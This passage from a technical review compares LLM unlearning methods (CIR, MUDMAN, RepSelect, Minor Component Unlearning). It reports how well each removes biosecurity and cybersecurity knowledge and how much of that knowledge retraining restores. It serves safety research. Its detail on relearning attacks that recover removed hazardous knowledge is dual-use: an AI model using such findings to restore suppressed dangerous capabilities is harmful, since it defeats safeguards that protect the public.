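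$$\Delta W=\sum_t g_t\otimes a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the vector of activations entering the matrix and $g_t$ is the gradient at its output. CIR collects these vectors from the forget set and finds their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Its assumption is that a direction common to many texts is unlikely to be specific to one fact. It removes the average direction from $a$ to get $a'$, and then removes the top $k$ components $v_i$:

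$$a_{\text{pure}}=a'-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i.$$

CIR filters the gradients in the same way and computes the update from what is left. Sondej and Yang chose 24 components for the activations and 36 for the gradients, though anything from 12 to 48 worked about as well. They pair the filter with a loss called MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers differ from the original ones.

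In the main comparison, CIR ran until WikiText loss reached 100.1% of its starting value, and the other methods ran until it reached 103%. After retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times the best baseline's on biosecurity and 30 times on cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because the baselines had almost no lasting effect. On cybersecurity, letting CIR run until loss had risen 1% added little lasting forgetting, which fits the threshold result.

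Some of the accuracy that returned may have come from guessing the longest option. Sondej and Yang found that the longest option was correct in 11 (52%) of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which retraining had raised accuracy. It was correct in one (14%) of the other questions, but there were only seven of those.

### MUDMAN and RepSelect

CIR developed from an earlier attempt to avoid damage instead of repairing it. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, start from the gradients of individual weights. If $u_j$ is the gradient of the unlearning loss for weight $j$ and $r_j$ the gradient of the retained loss, an unlearning step of size $\eta$ changes the retained loss by approximately

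$$-\eta\sum_j u_j r_j.$$

MUDMAN updates only weights where $u_j$ and $r_j$ have the same sign. Every term in the sum is then positive, so the step should lower the retained loss. The approximation holds only for small steps and for text like the retain data, so MUDMAN averages $r_j$ over recent batches.

MUDMAN also trains a copy of the model on the forget set and takes its unlearning gradients from that copy. The idea is that parts of the network holding unwanted knowledge can become inactive during unlearning, and further updates can't target them until training reactivates them.

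The MUDMAN experiments rejected any run that raised retained loss by more than 0.05 or, for biosecurity, lowered MMLU by more than one point. If the loss starts at 2.00 nats, a rise of 0.05 is 25 times the limit CIR later used. MUDMAN outperformed TAR, the leading earlier method, by 40% on three models with at most about a billion parameters. The paper leaves open whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or makes it harder to recover, and suggests using Deeb and Roger's independent facts to test this.

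Choosing weights one by one still allows some damage to other knowledge. Sondej and Yang unlearned a fact about one capital, then measured the damage to a fact about another capital relative to the effect on a paraphrase of the target. The damage was 33% of that effect when they filtered individual weights and 5% when they filtered whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. Those rows and columns correspond to parts of the activation and gradient vectors, which is why CIR works on the vectors.

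RepSelect, the 2026 method from Sondej and colleagues, keeps CIR's approach but weakens the shared directions instead of deleting them. It adds up the weight gradients over the whole forget set, finds the 512 strongest directions $v_i$ with their strengths $\lambda_i$, and changes each activation vector to

$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i.$$

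Of the 512 directions, the weakest keeps its full component, and one ten times as strong keeps a tenth. RepSelect treats the gradients the same way. Before these steps, it briefly trains a temporary add-on to bring out the unwanted behaviour, because unlearning can't target a tendency that the model isn't showing.

Sondej and colleagues also measured which directions the weight changes fall in. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 strongest directions in the biosecurity text accounted for 36% of the variation in ordinary biology text, so the two kinds of text share much of what those directions represent. When the researchers retrained the model on hazardous text, 34% of the weight change within the directions they analysed fell in those 50. The share was 33% to 41% for ordinary unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. Ordinary unlearning and retraining therefore change many of the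 same directions.

A more direct experiment restricted unlearning to one band of directions at a time. Updates in the weaker bands generally produced more forgetting, and retraining recovered less of it. On one test of harmful tendencies, the stronger bands looked better before retraining but lost their advantage afterward, so a developer who relied on the forget score alone would have chosen the wrong method.

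### How well RepSelect holds up

The main experiment covered three models and five datasets. Three datasets contain knowledge (biosecurity, cybersecurity and facts about famous people), and two contain tendencies (sycophancy and harmful replies about animals). Every method had the same KL limit of 0.01. The researchers then retrained each unlearned model on separate material for ten epochs and recorded the highest probability it gave to the unwanted answers.

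In all 15 combinations, RepSelect lowered this probability by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods, with a median of 10. These are the figures for biosecurity on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Answer probability before retraining | Highest probability during retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

NPO caused hardly any forgetting within this budget, so retraining had little to restore. This is a different problem from the one Deeb and Roger found. On tendencies, some of the other methods caused about as much forgetting as RepSelect within the budget, but retraining then almost completely reversed their effect.

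RepSelect's advantage was smaller when the Llama model had to write its answers to the biosecurity questions. The overlap with the correct answers after retraining was 28.3% for the original model, 25.2% for the best of the other methods and 16.9% for RepSelect. RepSelect's drop from the original model was therefore nearly four times as large as that of the best other method.

RepSelect also affected tendencies much less than facts. On Llama, it lowered the probability of harmful replies about animals from 15.6% to 12.8%, and retraining raised it to 17.8%. Sondej and colleagues point out that these are per-token probabilities, so small reductions compound. A 13% reduction in each token's probability leaves $0.87^{50}$, or about 0.1%, of the original probability of a 50-token reply. But that is the probability of one exact reply, and the model can express the same tendency in many other ways.

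They offer a mathematical reason for the method's resistance to retraining. Let $\sigma_i$ be the strengths of all the directions in the forget gradient, and suppose unlearning avoids the strongest $k$ completely. If retraining pushes on the same directions in the same proportions, the share of its squared weight change that overlaps with the unlearned part is

$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

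The overlap between the retraining and unlearning updates is small when a few directions dominate. A small overlap makes recovery less likely, but retraining can still restore an answer without reversing the unlearning update, because the model might produce the answer through other directions.

In the biosecurity experiments on Llama, retraining confined to the weaker directions raised RepSelect's answer probability only to 2.7%, less than ordinary retraining did. Retraining on harmless biology text or storing the weights less precisely changed the probability by at most 0.1 points.

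### Do looser budgets add lasting forgetting?

In RepSelect's budget sweep, the answer probability after retraining kept falling as the KL limit rose from 0.003 to 0.3. This suggests that the 0.1% threshold doesn't apply to every method, because if it did, allowing more damage beyond it would add only forgetting that retraining can reverse. If the loss rose by about as much as the KL, even the tightest budget was past the threshold, since a 0.1% rise is only 0.002 nats for a model that starts at a loss of 2.00.

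General damage may explain some of the extra forgetting at the loosest budgets, but not the gains at small ones. The probability after retraining was 7.7% at a KL of 0.003. In the main experiment, it was 3.8% at a KL of 0.01, where MMLU was almost unchanged. The two experiments had slightly different settings, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

The other methods fit Sondej and Yang's account better, because they achieved little lasting forgetting even with a limit a hundred times looser. On balance, the idea that damage to shared directions is easy to reverse looks sound, but the 0.1% figure seems specific to the runs in which Sondej and Yang found it. A rise in retained loss doesn't show how much of the change was along shared directions.

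The order of the updates may also matter. Sondej and colleagues found in early experiments that longer runs produced more forgetting before retraining, but less of it remained afterwards than with shorter runs. They suggest that later updates are less robust. RepSelect can make all its changes in a single update, so applying that update at several strengths and retraining each version would show the effect of damage without the effect of order.

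### Evidence from another team

Xiao and colleagues build on CIR and offer a similar explanation of why forgetting reverses. They measured the activations of Llama 3.1 8B before unlearning ($h_0$), after unlearning ($h_u$) and after retraining ($h_r$), and calculated how much of the change along each direction $v_k$ had been undone:

$$\text{recovery}_k=\frac{(h_u-h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u-h_0)\cdot v_k}.$$

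A value of 1 means that retraining completely reversed the change. Recovery was often above 90% in the dominant directions, where activations vary most, and much lower in the minor ones. Gradient ascent had mostly changed the dominant directions.

They also derive an approximate formula for recovery after $T$ retraining steps, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction and $c$ is a constant:

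$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}.$$

If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, the lower-variance direction will have recovered by less than 5% when the higher-variance one has recovered by 99%. By this formula, 100 times as much retraining would restore the lower-variance direction too, so the forgetting would be slow to reverse but not permanent. Xiao and colleagues argue that the training signal in minor directions averages out across examples, which would prevent full recovery even with that much retraining. The formula treats the network as approximately linear.

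Their method, *Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. It can be combined with CIR, which filters the weight updates. They tested both with Deeb and Roger's split into training and test groups. In this table, WikiText loss is relative to the original model's, which scored 65.1% on MMLU:

| Facts and method | WikiText loss | MMLU | Original forget score | After unlearning | After retraining |
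|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking | 1.132 | 61.8% | 57.6% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking with CIR | 1.001 | 65.0% | 57.6% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 1.001 | 64.7% | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU with CIR | 1.006 | 64.1% | 57.6% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| Biosecurity, MLP Breaking with CIR | 1.001 | 64.8% | 64.0% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
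| Years, RMU with CIR | 1.102 | 57.1% | 68.4% | 30.7% | 37.4% |

CIR's forgetting was much more durable than that of MLP Breaking alone, which supports Sondej and Yang's main result. However, some of the forgetting was reversed. With WikiText loss up by only 0.1%, CIR regained 17 points on cybersecurity and 7.6 on biosecurity. Sondej and Yang's threshold experiment measured loss on the retain set instead, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a developer who stopped at a 0.1% rise in WikiText loss could not assume that all the forgetting would last.

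The dates are an even clearer exception in the other direction. RMU with CIR raised the loss by 10%, a hundred times the threshold, yet retraining brought back only 6.7 points. General damage may have limited the recovery, since MMLU fell by eight points. On cybersecurity, the same combination raised the loss by 0.6% and regained 22.5 points. The loss on retained text isn't enough to predict how much retraining will recover.

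A score of 20.2% is below the 25% that guessing would give. If the difference isn't noise, the model has learned to avoid the right answers. Its weights then still depend on those answers, so under Deeb and Roger's definition the information is still in them.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the dominant directions were responsible by changing only which directions MCU removed. Removing the 32 most dominant left cybersecurity accuracy at 31.6% after retraining. Removing the next 32 left it at 36.9%, and removing 32 random directions left it at 37.6%, no better than CIR without MCU. MMLU and WikiText loss were nearly the same in all three cases, so checking either would not have shown which version forgot more durably.

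### Collapse that reverses and collapse that doesn't

Damage outside the margin can be just as misleading about what remains in the weights. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by what happens after retraining. Write $E_0$ for a model's score before unlearning, $E_u$ for its score after unlearning and $E_r$ for its score after relearning. Forgetting is *reversible* if

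$$E_u\ll E_r\approx E_0,$$

and *irreversible* if

$$E_u\approx E_r\ll E_0.$$

The loss can also be either targeted, meaning confined to the forget set, or catastrophic, meaning it has spread to the rest of the model. Developers normally want forgetting that is irreversible and targeted.

They used gradient ascent to make Qwen-2.5-7B forget a collection of mathematics problems, in six successive requests, and then retrained it. The size of the steps decided whether the model's score on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, came back:

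| Learning rate | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| 0.000005 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 77.8% |
| 0.00003 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

After unlearning, the three models look identical on this test. Relearning then shows that two of them still had most of what they needed to solve the problems, because a short round of training is very unlikely to have taught them grade-school mathematics from nothing.

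Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model, because some scores, such as 83.2%, are higher than the original model's. A simpler possibility is that the extra training on mathematics raised the scores. Retraining the original model on the same problems would separate the two explanations. Deeb and Roger include such a comparison in their recovery rate, but Xu and colleagues don't report one.

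A second model, Yi-6B, was trained to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. After 100 requests at a learning rate of 0.000005, gradient ascent had reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. Relearning restored accuracy to 80.0% and 65.0%. At a learning rate of 0.00003, both scores fell to zero and stayed near zero even after relearning.

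Stopping on a drop in retained capability would have halted all of these runs long before they collapsed. The milder runs on Yi-6B are closer to what this rule would allow. After one request, gradient difference at a learning rate of 0.000004 lowered forget accuracy from 78.9% to 73.8%, while retained accuracy rose slightly. Relearning brought forget accuracy back up to 76.9%. But the relearning used the forgotten text itself, so the recovery doesn't show whether the content was still in the weights or the model had just learned it again.

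Xu and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations. When the collapse was reversible, the main directions of the activations stayed close to those of the original model or returned to them after relearning. When it was irreversible, many layers changed and did not recover. These measurements can help a developer tell a temporarily disrupted model from a permanently damaged one. They are less useful for checking whether a single fact is gone, because losing it might barely change the overall pattern.

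A later version of *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* sorts the results into four types and reports that irreversible forgetting without general collapse is exceptionally hard to achieve. The 2025 experiments used gradient ascent, NPO and training on random labels, with and without retain terms. None of these methods filters out shared directions, so the result doesn't show that CIR or RepSelect would fail the same way.
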